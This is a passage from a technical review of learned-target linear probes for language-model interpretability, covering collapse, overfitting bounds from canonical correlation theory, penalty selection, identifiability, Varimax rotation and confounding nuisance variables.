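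They therefore limit the slope from both sides. For a number κ between 0 and 1, a function f is κ-increasing if, for all z₂ ≥ z₁,

κ(z₂ − z₁) ≤ f(z₂) − f(z₁) ≤ (z₂ − z₁)/κ

When κ = 1, the slope must be 1 everywhere, so f is the concept's value plus a constant, and the target is fixed. When κ = 0, f can be any non-decreasing function. When κ is between 0 and 1, f is invertible, so a correlation of 1 again means that the observation determines the concept.

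Since correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of f, the definition in effect limits the ratio between its steepest and shallowest slopes, which cannot exceed 1/κ². The logarithmic scale that fitted the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 is about six times as steep at the end of the century as at the start, so the definition allows it only if κ is about 0.41 or less.

How much protection does κ give? In the example with noise below 9, suppose the target has the smallest permitted slope up to 9 and the largest one above it. Its R² is then:

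| κ | Largest ratio of slopes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 0 | no limit | 1 |

At κ = 0.1, the value Domanovitz and Erez used in their simulation, the target can still score 0.88 while X carries no information about most of the range. At κ = 0.5 there is little room to exploit the easy part, but also little room to learn a new scale. Domanovitz and Erez acknowledge this trade-off but give no rule for choosing κ. They also had no efficient algorithm for finding the best κ-increasing target, so they adjusted the slope inside ACE by a rule of thumb.

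For some concepts, requiring a monotone target makes no sense at any κ. Days of the week form a cycle, so a function that increases from Monday to Sunday must drop when it returns to Monday. The researcher would have to choose where the cycle starts, and the target would jump there. The same kind of jump limits a probe for the raw angle to an R² of 0.61. Places on a map also have no single order.

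Even for time, monotone targets conflict with the requirement that features be uncorrelated. Two increasing functions of the same variable always have a positive correlation unless one is constant. A probe with monotone targets could therefore have only one feature, and would lose the bends in the manifold. McGill University's *Monotone Smoothing of the Growth Data* asserts that any meaningful transformation of time should increase. This is reasonable for a clock or a growth curve, but it excludes meaningful functions of time such as "in the 1980s", which rises and then falls.

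### A probe without labels

Collapse becomes harder to prevent when the probe has no concept values at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, without relying on human labels or on the model's answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A linear probe followed by a squashing function assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for each question is

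(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the two probabilities when they don't add up to 1. By itself it has a trivial solution, p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5 for every question. The second term excludes this solution by pushing one of the probabilities toward zero, much as the variance constraint excludes a constant target.

The probe can still reach another solution by detecting the word "Yes" and answering yes to every question. To make this harder, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

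Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the loss perfectly, though Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. Let h(q) be 1 for some arbitrary set of questions and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists in principle, but not that it could be linear or that training would find it.

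Experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, tested what CCS learns in training. The prompts asked the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with "Banana" added to a random half of them and "Shed" to the other half. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Across 50 random starts, a substantial number of its probes predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompts instead included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

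Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the label at the end matches the word in Alice's statement, rather than track her beliefs. CCS still fails under that explanation, since the probe has found something other than the sentiment. However, the random words are a deliberately extreme test. When the prompt gave Alice's opinion instead, an instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only after the prompt repeated her view emphatically.

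Labels partly protect the Manifold Probe from collapse. Its target must be a function of the label z, so a word that appears at random can't become a feature of time. But the probe ranks first whichever function of z the activations encode most cleanly, and that function may be uninteresting, such as parity.

### Learned targets for better predictions

Engineers also learn targets to make regression networks more accurate. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* (Stewart, Bach and Berthet, 2025), which appeared in 2026 as *Beyond Binning*, starts from the observation that networks often predict a number better when trained to classify it into bins. It replaces the hard bins with a learned encoder ψ, which turns the number y into probabilities over k classes. A network π predicts these probabilities from the input x, and a decoder turns them back into a number.

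If training only rewarded agreement between ψ(y) and π(x), the encoder could give every number the same code. The joint loss therefore combines three terms:

- the error in recovering y from its own code ψ(y)
- the mismatch between ψ(y) and π(x)
- the error in recovering y from the prediction π(x)

The recovery terms exclude a constant code, but Stewart and colleagues warn that the codes can still be nearly uniform. With two classes, for example, the code for y could be (0.5 + 0.01y, 0.5 − 0.01y). The decoder can recover y exactly by multiplying the difference between the two probabilities by 50. But the codes for different numbers are so similar that a wrong prediction barely affects the mismatch term, just as when f is divided by 100.

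To prevent it, they penalize the entropy of the codes, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. (The printed formula subtracts the entropy from the loss, which would reward uniform codes, but the intention is clear from the text.) They also start training with the decoder's values evenly spaced and with codes that resemble soft bins. With this start, a penalty weight as small as 0.000001 was enough, so the starting point may well contribute more than the penalty.

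On eight datasets, training everything jointly with 25 classes reduced the error by about a quarter on average compared with ordinary least squares. It matched or beat the other methods on all but one dataset, where it was behind by 0.001. The learned code alone contributed less than this, because when Stewart and colleagues trained the encoder first and then froze it, the errors were at most about 5% lower than with the better of their hand-picked soft bins. The large further gains from joint training came on the bicycle rental and superconductor datasets, where a network with the same output layer and a plain squared error had also done well.

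Requiring the code to recover y also rules out parity, because a decoder given only parity could return only 7 for even numbers and 8 for odd ones. An interpretability probe can't simply adopt this rule, because if a layer held only the parity of a number, the encoder would still have to represent the whole number, and the learned target would no longer describe what the layer contains.

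## How a learned target can overfit

A learned target can satisfy every constraint against collapse and still fit only noise. The Manifold Probe uses the same training data to fit both the p weights on the activations and the m coefficients that shape the target. If the target were fixed, only the weights could adapt to chance patterns in the sample, but a learned target can also change to match whatever the weights produce.

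### When a perfect fit is guaranteed

With four training examples, a target is a list of four numbers. The numbers must average zero, so any three determine the fourth, and every possible target is a point in three-dimensional space. If there are two activations and two basis functions, the predictions of a linear probe fill one plane through the origin of that space, and the targets fill another. Two such planes always share at least a line. The probe can predict a target on that line exactly, which gives a training R² of 1 whatever the four examples were.

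Centered data from n examples lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The possible predictions span p of these dimensions and the possible targets span m, so the two must overlap once p + m exceeds n − 1. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review of the method's theory, notes that the excess equals the number of perfect correlations. A probe without penalties would therefore return p + m − (n − 1) features that it predicts perfectly on those examples. With a fixed target, a perfect fit is not guaranteed as long as p is below n − 1.

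Modell's training sets are large enough to avoid this. For release dates, p + m is about 4,096 + 280 = 4,376, and there are some 14,750 training examples. For places, p + m is about 4,096 + 3,200 = 7,296, and there are 8,690 training examples. With 1,400 fewer places in the training set, the probe would have fitted some function of location perfectly.

A very flexible target can overfit even with a single activation. Suppose every work had its own release date and f could take any value at each date. ACE, the older alternating algorithm, updates the target by averaging the predictions over all examples with the same date. With one example per date, that average is just the prediction, so the updated target equals it. Huang and Xu analyse ACE for variables with finitely many values, where a large enough sample contains many examples of each value, but continuous dates need smoothing.

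### The score that noise can reach

Well before a perfect fit becomes certain, the training score is already inflated. Suppose the activations carry no information about the concept and the probe has no penalties. A fixed target then gets an average training R² of p/(n − 1), or roughly p/n. For the best learned target, write a = p/n and b = m/n. In large samples its training R² approaches

(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))²

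This is the upper edge of a distribution that Wachter derived in 1980 for the squared canonical correlations between unrelated variables. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula and shows that the largest squared correlation converges to this edge. When b is close to zero, the formula reduces to a, the value for a fixed target. When a + b = 1, it gives 1, which agrees with the dimension count above.

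The values in the last two rows of this table come from putting the approximate sizes of Modell's datasets into the two formulas. Modell does not report these values, and his penalties would lower them.

| | Release dates | US places |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (n) | 14,750 | 8,690 |
| Probe weights (p) | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Basis coefficients (m) | 280 | 3,200 |
| Training R² from noise, fixed target | 0.28 | 0.47 |
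| Training R² from noise, learned target | 0.41 | 0.97 |

For release dates, the number of basis coefficients is only 2% of the number of examples, yet learning the target raises the score from 0.28 to 0.41. Most of the increase comes from one term in the expanded formula, 2√(ab(1 − a)(1 − b)), which is 0.12 here although b is only 0.02. Adding a few target coefficients increases overfitting more when the probe already has many weights relative to the number of examples.

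The ranking reverses on new works. If the activations are normally distributed, the fixed-target probe would score about −0.4 and the learned-target probe about −0.6, because the learned-target probe has fitted the noise more closely.

The formula for the learned target requires only the activations to be normally distributed. Spline functions of a date aren't normal, but they don't need to be, because the proof in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* treats one of the two sets of variables as fixed. Real activations are at best roughly normal. In *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023) tested the theory on non-normal data by simulating 8,000 examples of two sets of variables, 1,000 in one and 1,500 in the other, with one real correlation between them. A single run with uniform noise and another with very heavy-tailed noise both came close to the theory.

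The theory also assumes independent examples, which is harder to defend for songs, films and books because works by the same creator have similar names and dates. The 14,750 works therefore contain less information than 14,750 independent examples would.

### Real features among the noise

Real features don't always stand out from this background. Bao and colleagues studied data with a few genuine correlations and found a threshold,

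r_c = √(ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)))

A feature whose true R² is below r_c ends up at the edge of the noise, where its score looks like any other. A feature with a true R² of r above the threshold gets an inflated training score of

r(1 − a + a/r)(1 − b + b/r)

In their simulation, with sets of 500 and 1,000 variables and 5,000 examples, noise alone produced values up to 0.50, and a feature needed a true value above about 0.17 to stand out from it. Features with true values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 appeared at about 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. A feature with a true value of 0.16 appeared at 0.50 and could not be distinguished from the noise.

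For the unpenalised version of Modell's probe, the threshold would be a true R² of about 0.09 for release dates and 0.72 for places, so a function of location with a true R² of 0.7 would be undetectable from the training scores. A function with a true R² of 0.8 would have a training score of 0.977, compared with 0.974 for noise.

Overfitting distorts the fitted functions as well as the scores. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the estimated variables converge to the true ones only if the number of examples grows faster than the number of variables. Their formulas can be used to estimate the accuracy of the learned target and the probe's prediction separately. For a function of time with a true R² of 0.3 and no penalties, the learned target would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the true function, while the prediction w·x would have a correlation of only 0.76 with the best possible prediction.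 The target is more accurate because it has 280 coefficients to estimate, while the prediction has 4,096. A plot of a learned function of time may therefore be trustworthy even when the probe's weights w are not. For a function of location with a true R² of 0.8, both correlations would be about 0.7.

### Reducing the freedom

The ridge penalty λ_w reduces the effective number of weights. Let d_j be the sum of the squared activations along the j-th principal direction. The j-th direction counts as d_j/(d_j + λ_w) of a weight, which is close to zero when the activations barely vary along it.

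In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress that probing datasets often have no more examples than activations, and that the strength of the ridge penalty then affects both a probe's accuracy and the direction it finds. Their probes classify yes-or-no concepts, but the same problem arises in regression. They refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the labelled data each time, and measured the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median similarity was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a preset one. Tuning also raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across layers and a larger set of 36 combinations.

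The smoothing penalty does the same for the target. For a wave of fixed height, the penalty on curvature grows with the fourth power of frequency, so a wave that repeats every year is penalized 10,000 times as heavily as one that repeats every decade. A penalty that barely affects variation over decades can therefore almost eliminate month-to-month wiggles.

A third option, which Modell suggests for small datasets, is to reduce the activations to their leading principal components before fitting the probe. With 500 components and no penalties, the score that a probe can get from noise would fall from 0.41 to 0.10 for release dates, but only from 0.97 to 0.61 for places, because the target still has its 3,200 coefficients. Principal components are also chosen without using the concept, so this step can discard part of a date if the network stores it in directions that vary little.

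More data also reduces overfitting, but slowly. When n is much larger than p and m, the noise score is roughly (√p + √m)²/n. Without penalties, reducing it to 0.05 would take about 130,000 works or 290,000 places. Modell estimates that the newest models might require tens of thousands of examples, which is plausible only because the penalties remove much of the freedom to fit noise.

### Choosing the penalties

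Someone still has to set λ_w and λ_f. Modell's preferred version of the probe chooses them anew in every round of alternating least squares, using one of two standard criteria. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) approximates the error on left-out examples by

GCV = (mean squared training error) / (1 − k/n)²

where k is the effective number of weights, and picks the penalty with the smallest value. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) treats the penalised coefficients as random draws from a normal distribution. The penalty determines how widely the draws are spread, and REML picks the spread that makes the observed responses most probable. Modell used REML for time and place.

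The convergence proof assumes fixed penalties, so if the penalties change between rounds, the procedure might never converge, or different starting guesses might lead to different targets. The alternating and closed-form versions also scale λ_f differently. To convert a penalty from the alternating version to the closed form, multiply it by 1 − ν/n, where ν is the feature's eigenvalue. For a feature with 1 − ν/n = 0.33, the closed-form penalty is about a third as large. Researchers can test convergence by freezing the final penalties, converting them, and comparing the alternating result with the closed-form solution.

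A more serious problem is that GCV and REML are designed for observed responses. In alternating least squares, the weights are fitted to the current target, which was itself fitted in an earlier round to the probe's predictions on the same examples. If those predictions contain noise, the target has already moved towards that noise, and the criterion counts the agreement as signal.

The place data show how bad this could get. Suppose again that the activations carry no information and that there are no penalties. For a fixed target, GCV comes to (1 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47)² ≈ 1.9. Predicting the mean every time would give 1, so the criterion correctly rejects the probe. For the best learned target it comes to

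(1 − 0.974)/(1 − 0.471)² ≈ 0.09

which looks like an R² of 0.91 on new data. For release dates the bias is much milder. GCV falls from 1.38 to 1.13, which is still above 1.

This is an extreme case, since penalties chosen from the first round onwards may keep the fit from reaching it. It can't inflate the R² values Modell reports, because he computed them on held-out data, where a badly chosen penalty would more likely lower the score.

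Ordinary cross-validation avoids both problems. For each candidate pair of penalties, the researcher fits both the target and the weights on most of the training data and scores them on the held-out remainder. Modell mentions this option but favours the closed-form criteria because they are faster. With ten values for each penalty, five-fold cross-validation requires 500 fits per feature.

### Smooth in which units?

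The smoothing penalty also partly brings back the choice of scale that learning the target was supposed to remove. It measures curvature with respect to the coordinate z, so it penalizes a logarithmic target when z is the calendar year. If z is log(2019 − year), the scale that matched GPT-2's representation of the twentieth century, it penalizes a calendar-year target but not a logarithmic one.

The difference is larger for local features, such as a smooth bump ten years wide. When z is the year, a bump around 1905 is penalized as much as one around 1995. On the logarithmic scale, the early bump is penalized about a hundred times as much, because the scale squeezes the early years together and makes the bump steeper. A probe that uses this scale would detect recent decades more easily than early ones, even if the network encoded them all equally well.

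A version of this problem occurs with places. At 40° north, a degree of longitude is 77% as long as a degree of latitude. If a penalty treats the two kinds of degree alike, it penalizes an east–west wave about a third as much as a north–south wave of the same length in kilometres.

With plenty of data and a weak penalty, the coordinate hardly matters, because the squared errors dominate the fit. With little data, a strong penalty pushes the target towards a straight line in whatever units the researcher chose, so the learned target appears to confirm those units. Refitting the probe with another coordinate and plotting both targets against the year is a simple way to check for this. If Llama 2's best function of time stayed close to the calendar year when the penalty favoured a logarithm, that would be much stronger evidence than Modell's fit in years alone.

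### Testing a learned target fairly

A fair test starts with a held-out score. The researcher fits f, w and b and sets both penalties on the training data, then compares f(z) with w·x + b on new examples without adjusting anything. The new examples should also not be closely related to the training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark kept each creator's works on one side of the split, whereas Modell describes a 50–50 split without mentioning creators. If works by the same artist fell on both sides, a flexible target could benefit more than a fixed one from memorised names.

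Shuffling the labels shows what score the whole procedure reaches by chance. The researcher assigns the dates to the works at random and reruns everything, including the search for f and the choice of penalties. If the dates were unrelated to the works, the real score would beat all of 99 shuffled scores only 1% of the time. The researcher should move dates between artists in blocks, because shuffling them work by work destroys the similarity between works by the same artist and makes the shuffled scores too easy to beat.

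Training scores without penalties need very few shuffles. Bao and colleagues' formula for the fluctuations implies that the noise score of 0.41 for release dates would vary by only about 0.002 between shuffles. They also prove that the next largest correlation after those above the threshold behaves like the largest in pure noise. Later features should therefore have to beat the best shuffled score, rather than the shuffled score of the same rank.

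Control tasks test for a different weakness, memorisation. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes of grammar. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict such labels on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity, and preferred probes with high selectivity.

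For release dates, a control task could assign each creator a random date, use it for all of that creator's works, and split those works between training and test data. A high held-out score would then show that the probe can recognise creators and look up a number for each. The target has to be learned separately for the control task, as it does for shuffled data.

Pimentel and colleagues argued against selectivity as a guide in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They said that researchers measuring how much information a representation contains should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker one only underestimates the amount. That argument applies less to the Manifold Probe, which is meant to find what a linear formula can extract from a representation. A control task is a useful check on whether that formula uses information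 about dates or names.

Finally, held-out data no longer give unbiased scores once a researcher uses them to make choices. Modell uses test R² both to rank features and to decide how many to keep. For strong features, picking the highest of several scores inflates R² very little, because with 14,750 test examples an R² of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.006. Selection matters more when scores are near zero. If a useless feature's predictions barely vary, its test R² is about as likely to be slightly positive as slightly negative, so counting every positive score as a dimension of the manifold would overstate the number of dimensions.

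Splitting the data three ways solves this. Gao and colleagues used 64% of their examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They chose the penalty and the best layer on the validation data, refitted the probe on the training and validation data together, and used the test data only for the final scores. With a learned target, the number of features, their order and the coordinate for the smoothing penalty should also be chosen on the validation data. The same proportions would give Modell about 11,100 places for training instead of 8,690, which by itself would lower the unpenalised noise score from 0.97 to 0.88. The test set would shrink to about 3,500 places, which is still enough to measure an R² of 0.35 to within about 0.013.

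## What the data identify and what they leave open

More examples reduce overfitting, but they do not fully determine a learned target. Different sets of features can describe the same manifold equally well, and a trend in the nuisance can look exactly like a feature of the concept. Modell considers an idealised case, with unlimited data and no penalties, to find the most that the Manifold Probe can determine. In this case, the activations follow the additive model x = φ(z) + η(ξ), where the nuisance ξ is independent of the concept z.

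His Lemma 2 states that in this case the learned features, combined with the directions from the second regression, reproduce the manifold exactly:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Here d is the number of dimensions the manifold spans, and φ(z) averages to zero over the dataset.

### Why the two regressions recover the manifold

The proof starts from the same fact as alternating least squares: for fixed w and b, the best f(z) is the average prediction at z, which is w·E[x | z] + b. Because the nuisance is independent of z, it has the same average η̄ at every value, so

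E[x | z] = φ(z) + η̄

The target must have mean zero, which removes the constants w·η̄ and b and leaves w·φ(z), rescaled to variance one. The first learned feature is therefore a linear combination of the manifold's coordinates. The printed proof omits the rescaling, which affects the size of f but not its shape.

Let F be the set of all such combinations. If the dataset covers the whole concept space, F has d dimensions. Each later feature must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so the best target is w·φ(z) with its components along the earlier features subtracted. Those components belong to F, so the remainder does too. After d rounds, the probe has d uncorrelated features in a d-dimensional set, so they span F. Any function uncorrelated with all of F has zero covariance with every activation, so its R² is zero. With unlimited data, exactly d features therefore have a positive R².

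The second regression gives

u_k = E[f_k(z)(x − x̄)] = E[f_k(z)φ(z)] + E[f_k(z)(η − η̄)]

Independence makes the last term zero, which leaves the coefficient of f_k when φ is expanded in the learned features. A Fourier coefficient is likewise the average product of a signal and a wave. Summing the terms u_k f_k(z) over k gives φ(z).

### What can change without affecting the fit

The table lists the changes that leave the probe's fit equally good, as well as the effect of using different data.

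| Change | Features | R² | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a constant vector from η to φ | Same | Same | Shifts as a whole |
| Reverse the signs of f_k, w_k, b_k and u_k | One changes sign | Same | Same |
| Rotate features with equal R² | Different | Same | Same |
| Rotate features with unequal R² | Different | Scores average out, same total | Same |
| Replace x by Bx, with B invertible | Same | Same | Becomes Bφ(z) |
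| Use a different mix of concept values | May differ | May differ | Same on shared values, apart from a shift |

The data don't determine the constant vector, because only the sum of φ and η appears in the activations. Modell's convention that φ has mean zero puts the origin at the average date in the dataset. No regression can locate an activation for "no date at all", so the length of φ(z) measures distance from the average title rather than the strength of the date.

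To see what happens when scores tie, take the circle with √2 sin z in one activation and √2 cos z in the other, but give both the same noise, with variance 0.25. Each feature then has an R² of 0.8, and so does √2 sin(z + c) for any angle c. The probe could return the pair

f₁(z) = √2 sin(z + c), f₂(z) = √2 cos(z + c)

with u₁ = (cos c, sin c) and u₂ = (−sin c, cos c). The sum u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) is √2(sin z, cos z) whatever c is. In a real sample, chance differences in the noise determine c, so two halves of the same dataset could produce features that look quite different. Researchers who compare layers or models should therefore compare the whole curves or the sets of readable functions, rather than the first feature of one with the first feature of the other.

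This works only if the researcher keeps all the tied features. Keeping just one feature of the equal-noise circle would reduce it to a straight segment whose direction depends on chance. Modell therefore requires a gap between the eigenvalues of the last feature kept and the first one dropped, but ties among the kept features do no harm. For places in Llama 2, the drop in R² after the third feature is a good reason to keep three. He gives no comparable reason for rotating exactly five features of time and 32 of place.

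The distribution of concept values affects even how the features rank. Suppose a network stores the year in one activation, with noise of standard deviation ten years. Another activation holds a wave that peaks in the middle of every decade, with equal signal and noise variance. If the dates are spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, the year has an R² of 0.80 and ranks above the wave, which has an R² of 0.50. If the dates run only from 1990 to 2020, they vary less, so the year's R² drops to 0.43 and the wave ranks first. The network and the part of the curve after 1990 are the same in both cases. Scores from datasets with different date ranges are therefore hard to compare.

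Without penalties, changing the coordinates of the activations leaves the features and their R² values the same but changes the curve. If B is an invertible matrix and x becomes Bx, the weights (Bᵀ)⁻¹w make the same predictions as before, while the writing directions become Bu and the curve becomes Bφ(z). For example, multiplying the first activation of the circle by ten makes a one-degree step near z = 0 ten times as long as one near 90 degrees, although all steps had equal length before.

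Distances along a curve, such as the logarithmic spacing of years in GPT-2, depend on the coordinate system. If the coordinates were stretched, a later layer's weights could undo the stretch, so linear readability gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates or the stretched ones. At least in Llama 2, there is still more reason to use the network's own coordinates than an arbitrary alternative, because a stretch would change the rescaling before each layer.

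In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) find the same freedom in a more general theory, where the representation is unobserved. They define a concept as a linear function of that representation. Under their conditions for identifiability, the data determine the concept's direction only up to an invertible linear map, and its value on each input up to a shift and a rescaling.

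### Varimax as a choice of rotation

Ranking features by R² selects one rotation, but the resulting features can be hard to interpret. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, selects another by maximising

Σ_k [ mean of f_k⁴ − (mean of f_k²)² ]

over all rotations. Since every rotated feature still has variance one, only the fourth powers matter. The average fourth power of a variable with mean zero and variance one is its kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for variables that usually stay near their mean but occasionally move far from it. Varimax therefore favours features that are close to zero for most inputs. Rohe and Zeng (2023), in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, illustrate this with a single point on the unit circle. Its coordinates satisfy x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂², and this is largest when one of them is zero.

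Statisticians long regarded such rotations as cosmetic. If the underlying factors are independent and normally distributed, the data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so nothing in them can single out a set of axes. Rohe and Zeng point out that normal distributions are the only exception: a theorem of Maxwell's from 1860 says that no other independent variables form such a cloud. In the preprint of the same title, Rohe and Zeng (2020) prove that Varimax recovers the original factors, up to their order and signs, under these conditions:

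- the examples are independent draws from one distribution
- the factors are independent of one another
- each factor has variance one
- each factor has a kurtosis above 3

The last condition holds for any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time. If works are spread evenly over seven decades, an indicator for one decade is zero six sevenths of the time, so it meets the condition. Its kurtosis is about 5.2, whereas that of an evenly spread calendar year is only 1.8. If a network stored the year along a separate direction, Varimax could increase its objective by mixing the year with other features.

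A more basic problem is that the recovery theorem requires independent features, and smooth, non-constant features of time cannot be independent of one another. As z moves along the timeline, two such features f₁(z) and f₂(z) trace a curve when plotted against each other, whereas two independent features with continuous ranges would fill a rectangle. Places have two coordinates, so two smooth features could be independent, but 32 could not. The theorem therefore does not apply to either of Modell's rotations.

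Varimax can produce what look like eras from a curve that contains none. Let t run from 0 to 1 over the period, and suppose the probe has learned two waves:

f₁ = √2 cos πt, which falls steadily from start to finish

f₂ = √2 cos 2πt, which is high at both ends and low in the middle

Rotating them by an angle θ gives a total fourth power of 3 + 6 cos²θ sin²θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, where the rotated features are

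cos 2πt + cos πt and cos 2πt − cos πt

The first of these is positive only in the first third of the period, and the second is positive only in the last third. The original waves had no boundary between eras, though an analyst might reasonably label these two "early" and "late".

Rotating five smooth features over 70 years should likewise tend to produce features concentrated on stretches of a decade or two, so the decade features in Llama 2 are weak evidence that the model treats decades as units. Boundaries that fell consistently at round years would be stronger evidence. The features that pick out states are more convincing, because there is no reason for a generic patch on the map to follow a state border. Running Varimax on a smooth artificial map with 32 features would show how closely such patches match states by chance.

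The finding that a linear probe can read the rotated features still holds, because they all lie in the set that Lemma 2 identifies. Only the further claim that the network has a separate factor for each decade depends on Rohe and Zeng's conditions. Even when those conditions hold, Varimax may fail to recover the factors if there are many of them or their kurtosis is barely above 3. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives conditions on the sample size, the number of factors and the kurtosis under which Varimax works or fails, but leaves the exact boundary open.

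### When the nuisance follows the concept

The proof of Lemma 2 uses independence twice: to make the average nuisance the same at every z, and to remove the nuisance from u_k. Without independence the same argument still works, but with the average activation E[x | z] in place of φ(z). The probe then recovers

φ(z) + E[η | z]

up to a constant vector.

Suppose a network does not encode the year at all, but one activation is 1 for books and 0 for other works. The share of books in the dataset rises in a straight line from 0.2 at the start of the period to 0.8 at the end, and the dates are evenly spread. The best target follows the average activation at each date, which is the share of books. Its R² is the variance of that share over time divided by the total variance of the activation:

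R² = (0.6²/12) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12

The probe therefore yields a time manifold, a straight segment along the "is a book" direction that is 60% as long as the gap between books and other works. Because the share of books rises linearly over time, the learned target is the calendar year, and a fixed target for the year also scores 0.12.

A learned target can do worse than a fixed one here, because a search over all functions of time will find a trend of any shape in the nuisance. If the share of books instead follows one full wave, from 0.8 down to 0.2 mid-period and back to 0.8, a fixed target for the year scores 0. The learned target takes the shape of the wave and scores 0.18.

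Ordinary held-out data do not expose the mistake, because the test works have the same trend as the training works. Shuffling the dates does not expose it either, because it breaks the link between dates and books, and the real score therefore easily beats the shuffled ones.

However, an imbalance like this one produces a value far below the 0.79 that the calendar year reaches in Llama 2. It could more plausibly explain part of the weaker features of time, especially if several properties of the works change over the decades and their effects add up.

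### Balancing and conditioning

One remedy is to balance the data so that the nuisance has the same distribution at every value of the concept. In the book example, the researcher could discard works at random until books and other works were equally common at every date. This would keep 70% of the data on average, and the false time feature would disappear. Weighting the rare combinations more heavily has the same effect without discarding anything, but it gives a few works a large influence on the fit. Neither method can balance a decade that has no books.

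Balancing only the test data requires fewer works and is enough to expose the problem. The probe trained on the unbalanced data predicts a later date for every book. On test data where books are equally common at all dates, these predictions only add error, and the R² is −0.12.

The alternative is to condition on the nuisance by analysing each kind of work separately. Among books alone, the activation in the example is constant, so no function of time can be predicted from it. Conditioning also checks the additive model, which implies that songs, films and books have the same time curve apart from a shift. This comparison requires dates that all three share, because differences in their dates can change the features and their order.

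Separate fits need a lot of data. If the three kinds were equally common, each would have about 4,900 training works for 4,096 weights. An alternative that needs less data is to fit all the works together but give each kind its own intercept in both regressions. In the example, the intercepts then account for the entire activation, and u is zero. The intercepts alone predict the year with an R² of 0.12, so the score should count only what the activations add to that.

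Both remedies work only for properties the researcher has labelled, and they can also remove part of the concept. Conditioning on whether a song is disco, for instance, would remove much of the legitimate information a model could have about its date. The researcher has to decide which properties belong to the concept and which are nuisance, because the activations don't determine this.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how much correlations between concepts interfere with probes. They generated 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They controlled the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating sentences that had both. They trained probes on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The probes' outputs matched the true labels about equally well up to correlations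 of roughly 0.5, and less well beyond that. When two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions.

In the book example, the correlation between the year and being a book is only √0.12 ≈ 0.35, well within the range that looked safe in the experiment. But the experiment tested concepts that the models do encode, so the probe could use a concept's own direction and ignore the correlated one. If the year has no direction of its own, the probe can find only the correlated property. A low correlation therefore offers little protection when the question is whether the network encodes the concept at all.

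Rajendran and colleagues avoid assuming independence by using several datasets. They start with an ordinary dataset and add others filtered for particular concept values, such as images of dark red objects. Filtering for red may also make apples more common. But in their model, filtering changes an input's frequency by a factor that depends only on the input's redness, so comparing the datasets can separate the two concepts. They prove that, under mild assumptions, n + 2 datasets are enough for n one-dimensional concepts. The theory assumes that the input determines the concept's value, so applying it would not show that a network lacks the concept.

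### Directions for decoding and for steering

The difference between the reading direction w and the writing direction u also matters to neuroscientists who decode brain states from recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call w the extraction filter and u the activation pattern. They warn that a surgeon who used a decoder's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

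In one example, two brain states differ in their average signal on channel 1 but not on channel 2. The best linear classifier still gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because channel 2 helps cancel the noise in channel 1. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the true state and channel 2 alone has 0.04, while their weighted sum reaches 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues prove that any set of linearly independent filters W has exactly one corresponding set of patterns,

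A = C W S⁻¹

where C is the covariance matrix of the recordings and S that of the filters' outputs. The same patterns result from regressing the recordings on those outputs. With ordinary least squares, using the labels instead gives the same directions, as in the second stage of the Manifold Probe. Filter and pattern point the same way if, for example, the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rarely true of brain recordings or of activations.

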